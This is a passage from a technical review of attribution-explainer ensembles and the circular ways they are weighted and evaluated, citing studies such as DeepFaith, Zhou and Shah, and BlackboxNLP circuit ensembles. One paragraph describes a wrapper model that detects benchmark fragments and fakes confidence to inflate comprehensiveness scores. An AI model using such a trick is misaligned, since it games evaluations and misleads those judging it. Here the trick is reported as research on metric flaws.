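On the bird photographs, the consensus matched the bird's outline better than any single network's map. About 15 networks came close to the result for all 85. Networks whose maps resembled the consensus also tended to classify more accurately, with a correlation of 0.91 for LIME on birds and 0.81 on ImageNet, but this pattern did not hold within the ResNet family. All these photographs had one main object. In an example with several, the consensus only partly matched their outlines.

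Averaging explanations across networks has a clearer purpose than averaging across different explainers. If the aim is to find the parts of a picture that networks generally use to recognise birds, each network provides one sample, and averaging should partly cancel the networks' individual peculiarities. Li and colleagues regard the result as an explanation of the data, not of any individual model.

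An individual model's peculiarities may be what we need to know. The old network AlexNet classified only 51% of the birds correctly, and its LIME maps matched the birds' outlines poorly, with an average precision of 0.343. If AlexNet relied on branches and sky, a map highlighting them would be correct. Replacing that map with the consensus would show a neat outline of the bird and hide a likely reason for the mistakes.

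Averaging attributions across models can give an explanation that fits none of them. Suppose model A outputs the first temperature column and model B outputs the second. The columns always agree, so the models make identical predictions on all the data. The version of SHAP that fills in baseline values gives (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. The average, (0.5, 0.5), is exactly right for a third model that outputs the mean of A and B. The same holds for any linear explainer, as long as nobody rescales the maps before averaging. But the average is wrong for both A and B, which matters if the second thermometer breaks, because A will carry on as before and B will fail.

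Real models with matching predictions also differ in this way. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets and selected the cases where all five predicted the same category. The rank correlation between two models' SHAP scores was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

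Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model, but some of it may come from the explainer. The trees used TreeSHAP and the logistic regression used KernelSHAP, which may have used different value functions. On five of the datasets, using LIME for every model shrank the gap from 0.26 to 0.08. A follow-up experiment showed perfect agreement between tree-based XGBoost models trained with different random seeds. But XGBoost does no random sampling by default, so these models were probably identical.

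In one example, XGBoost and the logistic regression both classed a defendant as likely to reoffend. XGBoost gave the most weight to prior convictions (0.38, with 0.24 for age), while the logistic regression gave the most to age (0.42, with 0.29 for prior convictions). Averaging the two puts prior convictions slightly ahead, at 0.335 to 0.33. If a court used the logistic regression, the averaged explanation would wrongly give prior convictions as the main reason for the defendant's classification.

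Caraker and colleagues explicitly distinguish between what one model learned and what models of its kind tend to learn. If two features are interchangeable, such as the two temperature columns, retraining can produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A fixed ranking that puts one feature above the other must be wrong for one of these models. They propose averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models, which gives interchangeable features a tie. The tie correctly describes the training procedure, which doesn't systematically favour either feature, but the model in use may rely much more on one of them.

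Two networks can be equally accurate and still compute different functions, in which case their attribution maps ought to differ. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of networks that read electrocardiograms, found a correlation of only 0.52 between the maps of accurate networks trained with different random seeds. The study treats this as a failure of the attribution methods, arguing that equivalent models should get equivalent maps, but the low correlation could also reflect real differences between the networks.

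*Beyond single-model XAI* varies the model and the explainer together. It averages explanations from a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network, using a different explainer for each, so a disagreement could come from either the model or the explainer. If one model predicts the opposite category, the method reverses the signs of its scores before averaging, so the combined explanation includes scores from a model that did not make the prediction being explained. The paper acknowledges that scores of *v*, *v* and −2*v* average to zero. On all five datasets, the average was less stable under small changes to the input than the most stable of the three individual explanations, although the paper presents the average as conservative and trustworthy.

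A consensus across models can mislead even when it is used to explain the data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but help a model remove noise from other features. Suppose one sensor measures the brightness of a lamp plus daylight, and another measures daylight alone. A model can recover the lamp's brightness by subtracting the second reading from the first. Gradients, SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give the daylight sensor a score, which is correct in that the model uses it. Every accurate model would use it in the same way, so the daylight sensor would score highly in the consensus, although its reading alone gives no information about the lamp.

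## Circular reasoning in building and testing a consensus

Researchers who build a consensus map must decide how much weight to give each explainer and whether the combined map is better than its members. They cannot check either decision against the true explanation, so they rely on tests and reference maps of their own, and the reasoning can easily become circular. A test may favour the explainers that resemble it. Researchers may use the same score to set the weights and to evaluate the result. They may also compare a method with a reference map that it helped to produce, or define the true explanation as whatever scores best. Some of this circularity does little harm, but some leaves almost no evidence for the result.

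### Tests that resemble the explainers they score

Leave-one-out, the text version of occlusion, deletes one word at a time and scores it by the change in the network's output. An ablation test that deletes a single word makes the same calculation. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, conclude that ablation tests measure how closely an explainer agrees with another attribution method, not how faithful it is.

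To demonstrate this, they explained a network that classifies film review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. Besides leave-one-out, they ran Marg, which replaces a word with likely alternatives instead of deleting it, and HEDGE, which scores a phrase by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding. They scored all three explainers with AOPC tests that changed the words in different ways. The figures in brackets are the weights these scores would produce in a consensus.

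| How the test changes the sentence | Leave-one-out | HEDGE | Marg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the top-ranked words | **0.541** (0.365) | 0.466 (0.314) | 0.477 (0.321) |
| Replaces the top-ranked words | 0.378 (0.346) | 0.324 (0.296) | **0.391** (0.358) |
| Pads the low-ranked words | 0.935 (0.329) | **0.978** (0.344) | 0.928 (0.327) |

Each explainer wins under the evaluation rule closest to its own. HEDGE's win is the least convincing, because Ju and colleagues produced it only by padding words instead of deleting or replacing them, and by altering the unimportant words instead of the important ones. HEDGE came last on every test that deleted or replaced words.

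The explainer with the largest weight changes with the rule, but every weight stays within 0.04 of one third, so a consensus of these three explainers would be close to a plain average under any of the rules. The circularity is therefore almost harmless here, but only because the test has so little influence on the weights. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that existing perturbation tests often struggle even to distinguish real attribution maps from random ones.

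The problem grows when the weights depend more strongly on the scores. Suppose random rankings would score 0.30 on both the deletion and the replacement test, and we subtract this from each method's score before calculating the weights. Leave-one-out, HEDGE and Marg would then get weights of 0.41, 0.28 and 0.30 under deletion, but 0.40, 0.12 and 0.47 under replacement. Changing how the test removes words would cut HEDGE's weight by more than half.

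A test can also measure exactly what an explainer computes. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, discuss a test that correlates each word's score with the effect of deleting that word. They prove that occlusion always gets the best possible result, since its scores are those effects. On their film-review network, occlusion scored 1.000, and the next best standard explainer, LIME, scored 0.527. If occlusion, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients were weighted by their results on this test, occlusion would get 41% of the total weight. It would get 19% if the weights were based on comprehensiveness, which Zhou and Shah average over the removal of more and more words.

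Tan's entropy-based test similarly favors Integrated Gradients when both use the same baseline. The test replaces pixels with the maximum-entropy baseline, which is also one of the Integrated Gradients baselines that Tan uses the test to compare. If a pixel already equals the replacement value, the test cannot change it. Integrated Gradients with the same baseline always gives this pixel a score of zero, while a version with another baseline may give it a high score that cannot improve its test result.

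Despite this advantage, the maximum-entropy baseline did not win on every network. On the fully connected network, it scored 0.321, and the best baseline of any other kind scored 0.274. On the convolutional network, its plain grey version came first with 0.542, just ahead of the zero baseline with 0.531. On ResNet18, it scored 0.445, below Gaussian noise with 0.451. It would be fairer to repeat the comparison with several replacement values and check whether any baseline wins when the test uses another baseline's value.

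Ju and colleagues advise against using ablation tests for any quantitative comparison of explainers, which is a stronger conclusion than their experiment requires. The fall in output after deleting a word reflects how the network behaves, and the test matches leave-one-out exactly only when it deletes single words. A test that deletes a fifth of the sentence also captures joint effects that leave-one-out misses. Still, success under one removal rule should not be treated as accuracy in general.

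### Scores that set the weights and then judge the result

If researchers choose weights to raise a score, the combined map should do well on that score whether or not it is closer to the truth. Zhou and Shah go further and search directly for the best-scoring map. They call a metric solvable if some map achieves its best possible value and a search can look for that map without knowing the truth.

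They optimized comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, which depends only on how a map ranks the words. The average sentence in their data has 19 words, which can be ranked in about 10¹⁷ ways, too many to try. They therefore used a beam search, which tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, tries every remaining word in second place, and so on until all the words are ranked.

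They also built reviews in which they knew what the network had to rely on. They assigned each review a random label and added a short sentence that revealed the label, such as "Overall it looks cheap." for a negative review. A network trained on these reviews can predict the labels only from the added words. In one version both categories had an added sentence, and in the other only the positive reviews did. The last two columns show what share of the added words each explainer ranked at the top.

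| Map | Target score | Added words found, both categories | Added words found, positive only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | **0.720** | 67% | **92%** |
| LIME | 0.649 | **72%** | 84% |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 61% | 75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 | 60% | 70% |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | **72%** | 79% |
| Plain gradients | 0.218 | 70% | 77% |
| Random | 0.006 | 25% | 24% |

The search clearly beat every explainer on its target score. It also found the most added words when only the positive reviews had them. Deleting the added sentence then turns a positive review into something like a negative one, so the metric gives the right words high scores. When both categories had an added sentence, deleting it left a review that resembled neither category, and the search did worse than plain gradients, which had by far the lowest target score of the real explainers. The comparison is indirect because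 the target scores come from a network trained on ordinary reviews, but it is still a clear reason not to read a large gain in score as a gain in accuracy.

Zhou and Shah draw a more favourable conclusion and recommend the search to practitioners. They tested its maps on four other metrics to see whether it had just exploited the details of its target metric. The maps did best on one, needing the fewest deletions to change the predicted category (25% of the words, against 28% for LIME), and were competitive on two more. On the fourth, random rankings came first, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a flaw in the metric. The search's advantage also did not collapse when they added noise to the rankings. These results are good evidence against crude overfitting, but all four metrics delete or restore words, as the target metric does.

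Scores can rise even when neither the explanations nor the model's ordinary predictions change. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, put a detector in front of a model that classified film reviews. The detector identified whether an input was a complete review, only the words an explainer had highlighted, or only the remaining words. The system passed complete reviews to the original model, but assigned the prediction full confidence when given only the highlighted words and zero confidence when given only the remaining words.

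With explanations taken from the model's attention weights, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89. Even the score for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored on the original model. Nobody would do this by accident while fitting weights for a consensus, but it shows that two models with the same predictions on ordinary reviews can get very different scores, depending on how they treat fragments that no user will submit.

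Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes a slower form of this problem. A score may be valid for the systems researchers first checked it on, but become less valid as developers build new systems mainly to raise it.

One safeguard is to fit the weights on some altered inputs and test them on others, as Decker and colleagues did. This catches weights that suit only the chance features of a small sample, but not a fault in the metric itself. If painting part of a photograph white makes that part look like another category, the same can happen in new photographs, and the fitted weights will still score better because of it.

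Testing on a different metric is a stronger check. The gains that Decker and colleagues obtained on infidelity carried over to similar measures but not to ROAD. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several diverse metrics and reporting where they disagree, citing work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly. The metrics also need to work in different ways. Most of them alter the input and measure how the output changes, so they may all respond to how strange the altered inputs look. *AttributionLab* (2023) compared such metrics with a truth designed into the network. When the network reacted to unfamiliar inputs, the metrics ranked explainers quite differently from how the designed truth ranked them.

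### A reference map that contains the method under test

Tan uses a hybrid explainer that includes Integrated Gradients to choose the baseline for Integrated Gradients. The version already in the hybrid therefore influences how the alternatives to it are judged. Xu and colleagues introduced a similar circularity when they checked each explainer's ranking against the combined ranking.

How much one vote matters depends on its weight. Suppose we put all maps on a common scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let *w* be the weight of the Integrated Gradients map in the pool. The covariance between a candidate map *B* and the consensus *C* is then

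$$\mathrm{Cov}(B, C) = w\,r_{\text{own}} + (1 - w)\,r_{\text{others}}$$

where *r*own is the candidate's correlation with the Integrated Gradients map in the pool and *r*others is its weighted average correlation with the other members. The candidate with the highest covariance also has the highest correlation with the consensus. Tan used rank correlation, which behaves similarly but does not follow the formula exactly.

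If Tan's published entropy-based scores were the weights, Integrated Gradients would hold 3% of the total on the fully connected network and 6% on the convolutional one. Suppose the weight is 6% and the Integrated Gradients map in the pool uses a zero baseline. The zero-baseline candidate is identical to that map, so it has a correlation of 1 with it. Suppose also that its correlation with the other members is 0.500, and that a candidate with a lighter baseline has correlations of 0.9 and 0.505. The covariances are then 0.5300 for the zero baseline and 0.5287 for the lighter one, so the zero baseline wins even though the other members correlate more strongly with the lighter one. The margin is tiny, but Tan counts only which baseline wins on each image.

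The other methods in the pool introduce a larger bias. Those related to gradient multiplied by input would hold 39% of the weight on the fully connected network, and they all in effect measure from a baseline of zero if DeepLIFT's reference input is zero. They could therefore pull the winning baseline towards zero even if Tan removed Integrated Gradients.

On Tan's first two networks, this pull and the maximum-entropy hypothesis predict the same result, because the entropy peak is also close to zero. On the other two, the pull would work against the hypothesis, which might partly explain why the winning shades moved only part of the way towards the entropy peak. The circularity could therefore have made some of Tan's evidence look weaker than it was. The baseline for the pool's version of Integrated Gradients is unknown, but if it was already maximum entropy, that version would have favoured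 the hypothesis instead.

The weights are also a problem, because they appear to come from the kind of ablation test that Tan criticises. Tan's own test would not have solved this. It uses the maximum-entropy baseline as its replacement value, so the weights would have depended partly on the hypothesis they were used to test. A plain average would avoid both difficulties.

Even if we leave a method out of the reference when judging it, near-copies of it in the pool can still inflate its score. Suppose a pool contains two identical methods and a third whose maps are unrelated to theirs, all on the same scale. Each identical method's map has a correlation of 0.71 with the average of the other two methods' maps, while the third method's map has a correlation of 0 with the average of the identical pair. The identical methods look more accurate only because each one's copy remains in the reference.

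Leaving out the whole family would fix this example. In Tan's pool, this means removing every method that uses a zero baseline, openly or in effect. Guided Backpropagation, Deep Taylor decomposition and similar methods would then have much more influence on the consensus, and their maps may barely depend on the predicted category. The consensus would be more independent of Integrated Gradients but perhaps no closer to the true explanation.

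Leaving a method out of the consensus does not change what its score measures, which is agreement with a reference. Zhou and Shah point out that any explainer can become a metric if we score other maps by how close they are to its own. That explainer then gets a perfect score by definition. Rawal and colleagues add that scores based on agreement can be very coarse. For a model whose two features have importances of 0.7 and 0.3, a rank-based measure rates every explanation that ranks the features correctly as equally good, whatever importances it assigns them.

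The direct self-vote in Tan's experiment is easy to remove and probably minor. The shared preference for a zero baseline is a more serious problem, because the experiment was meant to identify the best baseline.

### DeepFaith and the best-scoring explanation

The most ambitious approach defines the true explanation as the map that scores best on faithfulness metrics. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) start from ten such metrics that often disagree, derive a single map that would be optimal on all ten, and regard it as a theoretical ground truth.

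Let *I*₁ to *I*ₙ be any list of sets of features, and let Δᵢ be the change in output when we remove the set *I*ᵢ. The optimal map *s*\* has to maximise the correlation τ between the summed scores and these changes:

$$s^* = \arg\max_s\ \tau\left[\Big(\sum_{j \in I_1} s_j, \ldots, \sum_{j \in I_n} s_j\Big),\ (\Delta_1, \ldots, \Delta_n)\right]$$

The same map must do this for every possible list. Four of the metrics, including faithfulness correlation and a version of infidelity, measure such correlations, so the map is optimal on them almost by definition. Guo and colleagues prove that its ranking of the features is also optimal on the other six, which include deletion and insertion.

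The proof assumes that an optimal attribution map exists. One does exist for some models, such as those where each feature raises the output by a fixed amount regardless of the other features. Those amounts are the optimal map, but models this simple can be explained without combining several attribution methods.

Other models have no optimal map. An optimal map would have to rank every pair of removals correctly, because any two removals form a valid list. No single map can do this for the butterfly classifier with two interchangeable wings.

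This objection is serious because the example needs only an ordinary network that can recognise a butterfly from either wing. The theorem also assumes one fixed measure of correlation and one of change, whereas the experiments use several of each. So even where an optimal map exists, the proof does not quite cover the ten metrics as Guo and colleagues ran them.

They could not compute the optimum directly, so they trained a network to approximate it. In one task, they ran 14 explainers on 20,000 photographs and scored patches instead of single pixels. If two maps of the same photograph had a cosine similarity above 0.90, they kept only the first. They then scored the remaining maps on all ten metrics and discarded those that fell below the 13th percentile on any metric.

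The network learned to reproduce the surviving maps. If several different maps of one photograph survive, it learns a compromise between them, which is a kind of consensus. Later in training, the goal gradually changed to maximising the correlation between summed scores and changes in output. Removing near-duplicates improves on Tan's procedure, which may have counted the same DeepLIFT map twice. But the metrics are used to select the maps the network learns from, one of them closely matches the later training goal, and all ten are used to evaluate the result.

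Guo and colleagues compared explainers by their average rank across the ten metrics, using test samples the network had not seen in training. *DeepFaith* came first on ten of 12 tasks and tied for first on the other two, both news classification tasks. On retina scans classified by the vision transformer DeiT, its average rank was 3.4, against 4.2 for KernelSHAP, the next best. But it came first on only one of the ten metrics there, and an optimal map would have come first on all of them. Because the network is only an approximation, this result does not refute the theory, but it hardly supports treating the network's maps as the truth.

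The same task shows where the improvement came from.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained only on surviving maps | 0.463 | 0.913 |
| Network trained only on the correlation | 0.830 | 0.763 |
| Network trained on both | 0.356 | **0.944** |
| KernelSHAP | **0.314** | 0.888 |

The learned consensus on its own did worse on deletion than nine of the 14 original explainers. Optimising the correlation as well made the maps much better, but optimising the correlation alone failed badly. The pool of explainers seems to have been most useful here as a starting point for the optimisation.

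The ten metrics also provide less evidence than ten independent tests would. One, region perturbation, measures the average fall in output as the top-ranked features are removed, while another, deletion, measures the average output that remains. The two should add up to the network's original confidence. For every method on the retina task, their sum is between 0.994 and 0.999, so they rank the methods almost identically. A third metric, which removes features in the same order, gives the same ranking as region perturbation. The average rank therefore counts nearly the same result three times.

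The results on unseen test samples show that the network can produce high-scoring maps for new inputs. On one task, it takes about 3 milliseconds per photograph, compared with 121 for LIME. But the claim to have found a ground truth is circular. Under the theory, the best-scoring map is correct by definition, so no result on these metrics could show that it is wrong.

### Checks from outside the circle

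Some checks avoid the usual scores. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) argue in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, we should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For SHAP, they group the training cases by a feature's value, average the feature's SHAP scores in each group, and join the averages into a curve. To predict a new case, they read each feature's effect from its curve and add up the effects. They then compare the result with the model's own prediction on data they did not use for the explanation.

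The test fits only the overall level to the model, so the explanation's accuracy cannot come from a second model. On synthetic data with independent features, SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature varies. On real data with dependent features, SHAP did best. The same test could be applied to a consensus of explainers, which would have to do better than its members on new data to justify the extra work.

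The test has its own bias, because it adds up a separate effect for each feature. No sum of single-feature curves can reproduce the product in the function *x*₁*x*₂ + 2*x*₃, so the test would penalize even correct Shapley values. It also suits tables better than photographs. The same pixel can show sky in one picture and a wing in the next, so a curve linking its brightness to its importance would mean little.

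Selbæk and Hammer also test the metrics by damaging explanations on purpose and checking which metrics detect the damage. Infidelity failed when they shuffled the explanation's scores, and two measures of simplicity scored the damaged explanations better than the intact ones. Anyone planning to set weights with a metric could run this check first, since a metric that cannot detect damage of a known size should not determine how much each explainer counts.

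Zhou and Shah suggest judging explanations by whether they help people do something, such as find a fault in a model. This avoids the circular reasoning. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness metric were all poor predictors of how useful explanations were to people. But usefulness is different from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation marks shows that an explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful at all.

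### Choosing a metric openly

A researcher can also define the explanation by a metric. If the explanation of a film review means the ranking with the highest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, then a high score is the goal. This makes the claim narrower, but testing it with that score is no longer circular.

The definition may also make the pool unnecessary. On film reviews, even the simplest version of Zhou and Shah's search, which keeps one partial ranking at a time, scored 0.697 in 0.38 seconds, while LIME scored 0.649 in 4.75 seconds. The search becomes much harder with more features, because ranking *n* features this way takes about *n*²/2 trials. That is under 200 for a sentence of 19 words but about 1.3 billion for a photograph of 50,176 pixels. For such a photograph, a weighted pool might get close to the optimum with little computation, and its score would properly measure how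 close it came.

Even an openly stated definition needs to be justified. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons to give people who are refused credit. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with the profile of someone the bank approved. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their risk scores among the factors, and lists those with the largest shares in the applicant's notice.

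Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a notice of fixed length, this choice always gets the highest possible score on a version of faithfulness correlation. If the bank tested its notices with that metric, no other procedure could score higher. Shanklin and colleagues use this result to show what the procedure assumes and to ask which of those assumptions the law supports. They do not treat it as proof that the notices are right.

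US rules require the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually scored, and forbid leaving out a principal one. This supports judging a notice by whether it matches the model, not by how sensible it sounds. But the rules do not prescribe a method for picking the reasons. One official example compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and another with all applicants. Changing the comparison could change the reasons, so the bank would still have to defend its choice of reference profile, even if the notice scored well.

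## Testing a consensus where the truth is known

Researchers can avoid circular tests by building a case where they know the true explanation, then checking whether the consensus comes closer to it than the individual methods do. They can generate data in which only certain features determine the label, or set a network's weights by hand. In both cases they know the truth before they choose which attribution methods to combine or which ablation test to use.

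### Tan's toy tables

Tan used artificial tables for which the true explanation is known. Each table has 10,000 rows and *f* features, of which *k* determine the label. The true explanation gives those *k* features a score of 1 and the others 0. If *k* is more than 1, the label depends on all *k* features jointly, so a network can't succeed by learning only some of them. Tan trained a two-layer network on 80% of the rows, and it labelled every row correctly, including the 20% it wasn't trained on.

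Tan used these tables only to compare baselines for Integrated Gradients and never tested the hybrid explainer on them. The omission is surprising because running the pool on such a small network would have taken little computation.

The tables would have been an easy test because they allow so few combinations of features that most rows are duplicates and the test rows largely repeat the training rows. Perfect accuracy shows that the network classifies these combinations correctly, but not how it behaves between them, where the Integrated Gradients path runs. The planted truth also assigns the same scores to every row. Suppose the label is 1 only when two features both equal 1. In a row where the first is 0 and the second is 1, changing the first flips the label and changing the second does not, yet the planted truth gives both features a score of 1.

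### Networks built by hand

Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, set every weight of a small convolutional network by hand instead of training it. Its input is a grid of nine patches, some of which contain a simple pattern. Logical rules define the categories. One requires a certain pattern in two particular patches, another requires it in exactly one of the two, and a third requires it to be absent from four patches.

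They derived the true map by tracing each category score back through the network. A unit that computes AND passes its full influence to both inputs, while a unit that computes OR divides it among the active ones. They then compared 14 explainers with this map. Their "correctness" score, from 0 to 1, rewards accurate attribution to the pixels that contributed and penalises attribution to others. The version of the score used below ignores the signs of the attributions.

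| Explainer | Correctness (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | **0.93** | **0.13** | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.69 | **0.13** | 0.93 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.64 | **0.13** | **0.95** |
| Occlusion | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| RISE | 0.34 | **0.13** | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.83 |

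This is a problem for weights based on ablation scores, because RISE does as well as Integrated Gradients on deletion and slightly better on insertion, although its maps are far less correct. Brandt and colleagues noticed that the RISE maps seemed shifted but could not find out why. A constant added to every score could explain only part of the lower correctness, because it wouldn't change the order of the pixels. On a measure that uses only the order, Integrated Gradients scored 1.00 and RISE 0.20.

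Weights proportional to the insertion scores would give each of the 14 explainers between 6.6% and 7.5% of the total, so the consensus would be almost a plain average. RISE would get slightly more weight than Integrated Gradients. Weights proportional to correctness would give Integrated Gradients 11.5% and RISE 4.2%.

Another ablation score, a version of faithfulness correlation, worked better, but only for some explainers. It ranked the seven that score each colour channel separately almost exactly as correctness did. But it gave values close to zero to all seven that produce one score per pixel, including plain gradients, which had a correctness of 0.63. Using it to weight a mixed pool would therefore mostly favour one map format over the other.

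Even in a hand-built network, researchers have to decide what counts as the true explanation. Brandt and colleagues chose the pixels that affected the category's score over several alternatives, such as the pixels that would have affected it had they been different. The last step of their calculation multiplied each active pattern's influence by the pixel values, much as gradient times input does. That method and Integrated Gradients may therefore have succeeded partly because of this definition.

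When an image belonged to a category because a pattern was absent, no explainer fully showed this. Many explainers ignore units that were inactive on the image, and averaging the explanations can't restore evidence that all of them leave out.

### Logical rules and irrelevant inputs

A trained network is more realistic, but it may solve the task in several ways. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tried to allow for this with 21 datasets whose labels follow from AND, OR and XOR rules (XOR is true when exactly one input is true). Instead of treating a single map as the truth, they worked out every smallest set of inputs that could determine the label. For example, if two inputs to an AND are both false, either one alone determines the label.

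Most of the datasets also contain inputs that never affect the label. An explainer fails on a row if it scores an input needed for the answer below the highest-scoring irrelevant one. This avoids having to decide what a score of zero means. The experiments covered 14 explainers on small convolutional networks and transformers, and the main analysis includes only networks with perfect test accuracy.

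Integrated Gradients did best but still failed on 26% of rows, averaged over the categories. DeepLIFT failed on 32%, KernelSHAP on 45%, and the worst method, a version of LRP for transformers, on 53%. These figures are generous, because Schwenke and Atzmueller treated each method's negative scores in whichever way gave it the fewest failures. XOR, where the effect of each input depends on the others, was generally the hardest rule.

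Some of these failures may not come from the explainers. Schwenke and Atzmueller point out that changing an irrelevant input will probably alter a network's numerical output slightly, even if the predicted category stays the same. An explainer that gives this input a small score then describes the network correctly, even though the score doesn't match the rule.

They also used the planted rules to examine tests that remove inputs and retrain the network. After hiding the low-scoring inputs, they worked out what share of the labels still followed logically from the rest. The retrained networks' accuracy exceeded that share by 22 to 54 percentage points, depending on the explainer. Even allowing for sensible guesses, a gap of 4 to 21 points remained. The pattern of hidden inputs must have revealed some of the labels, so a retraining test can underestimate how much an explainer has removed.

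### Planted objects in pictures

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes of simple objects, with questions about them. For a question about the colour of the small sphere, the evidence should be on that sphere, while a question about another object in the same scene has a different correct region. An explainer that just outlines every object will therefore do badly.

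Arras and colleagues compared ten explainers. One of their measures is the share of a map's attribution that falls on the correct region. Another takes as many top-ranked pixels as the region contains and counts how many lie inside it. Some of their results contradicted earlier comparisons made without planted truth.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses simpler pictures, with filled or empty circles, squares and triangles placed on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?*. It takes the shape as the true explanation. Its networks reached about 99% test accuracy, which the paper treats as evidence that they relied on the shapes rather than the backgrounds. That inference is reasonable, but a network could tell a triangle from a circle by one corner. A map that highlighted only that corner would then be right, even though it missed most of the shape. Planted objects are therefore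 better for detecting attribution in the wrong place than for checking each pixel's exact score.

### Combined maps against planted truth

All these studies tested single explainers. Few studies have tested a combined explanation against planted truth, and the clearest test combines explanations of several models. Rengasamy, Rothwell and Figueredo (2020), in *Towards a More Reliable Interpretation of Machine Learning Outputs for Safety-Critical Systems*, chose which features would matter and how much, then generated tables of data to match. They trained several kinds of model on these tables and scored the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much the model's error rises.

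They combined the results using the mean, the median and several rules for excluding outliers. One rule ranks the features within each set of scores, finds each feature's most common rank, and averages the feature's scores from only the sets that rank it there. If three sets rank a feature first and one ranks it second, the rule excludes the fourth set's score for that feature.

Rengasamy and colleagues found that combining several importance methods gave 15% less error overall than existing approaches, which they represented by a single importance method averaged over several models. They justify averaging with the formula σ²/*N*, which assumes independent errors. If the errors were independent, tripling the number of unbiased estimates would reduce the typical error by 42%. The gain was probably more modest because the methods shared much of their error, although the number of estimates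 may not have tripled, since not every method applies to every model.

The study supports averaging more than it supports Tan's procedure, because none of the combining rules used ablation scores as weights. The planted importances also describe the whole dataset, whereas the hybrid explainer is supposed to explain one network's prediction for one image.

More recent work combines methods for finding circuits in language models. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular task, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a gift. Circuit-finding methods score the connections between components, much as explainers score pixels, and keep the highest-scoring ones. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined several of these methods on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5-0.5B.

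The parallel ensemble averages the scores of three fast methods that each approximate the effect of replacing a connection's activity with its value on a different input. The sequential ensemble uses one fast method's scores as the starting point for a slower method that learns which connections to remove. The hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores. The plain mean worked better than a weighted average, the maximum or the minimum.

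They tested the circuits by replacing everything outside them. Let *m* be how strongly a network prefers the correct answer, *N* the whole network, *C* the circuit and ∅ a circuit with no connections. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A value of 1 means that the circuit gives the correct answer as large an advantage as the whole network does. When this value is plotted against circuit size, the circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so a distance of zero is ideal.

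| Method | Performance ratio (higher is better) | Distance from the model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single fast method | 1.59 | **0.03** |
| Parallel ensemble | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Sequential ensemble | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid ensemble | **1.83** | **0.03** |

These are averages over three combinations of model and task. Averaging the fast methods alone did not improve the mean performance ratio, and on multiple-choice questions it reduced the ratio from 1.15 to 0.79. Most of the hybrid's gain seems to come from adding the slower method.

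A higher performance ratio also doesn't mean a better explanation. When the ratio is above 1, at least some of the circuits favor the correct answer more strongly than the whole network does. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) suggests using the distance instead when the aim is to explain everything the model does on a task. By that measure, the hybrid only tied with the single method.

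Both measures are ablation scores, so neither compares the circuit with a known one. The same benchmark also includes InterpBench, a test that uses a network trained to contain a known circuit. Arad and colleagues' InterpBench results include five versions of the fast methods but no ensembles.

| Method | Distance from the model, GPT-2 (lower is better) | Known circuit, InterpBench (higher is better) |
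|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching, average activity as replacement | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, activity from a different input | **0.03** | 0.73 |
| With Integrated Gradients over inputs | **0.03** | 0.71 |
| With Integrated Gradients over activations | **0.03** | **0.81** |

Mondorf and colleagues used the method in the fourth row as their best single method. It is the weakest of the five on the known circuit, behind even a method that did far worse on GPT-2. The columns use different networks, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they do mean that the ensembles' good ablation scores cannot replace the missing InterpBench results.

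### Unplanned solutions and toy tasks

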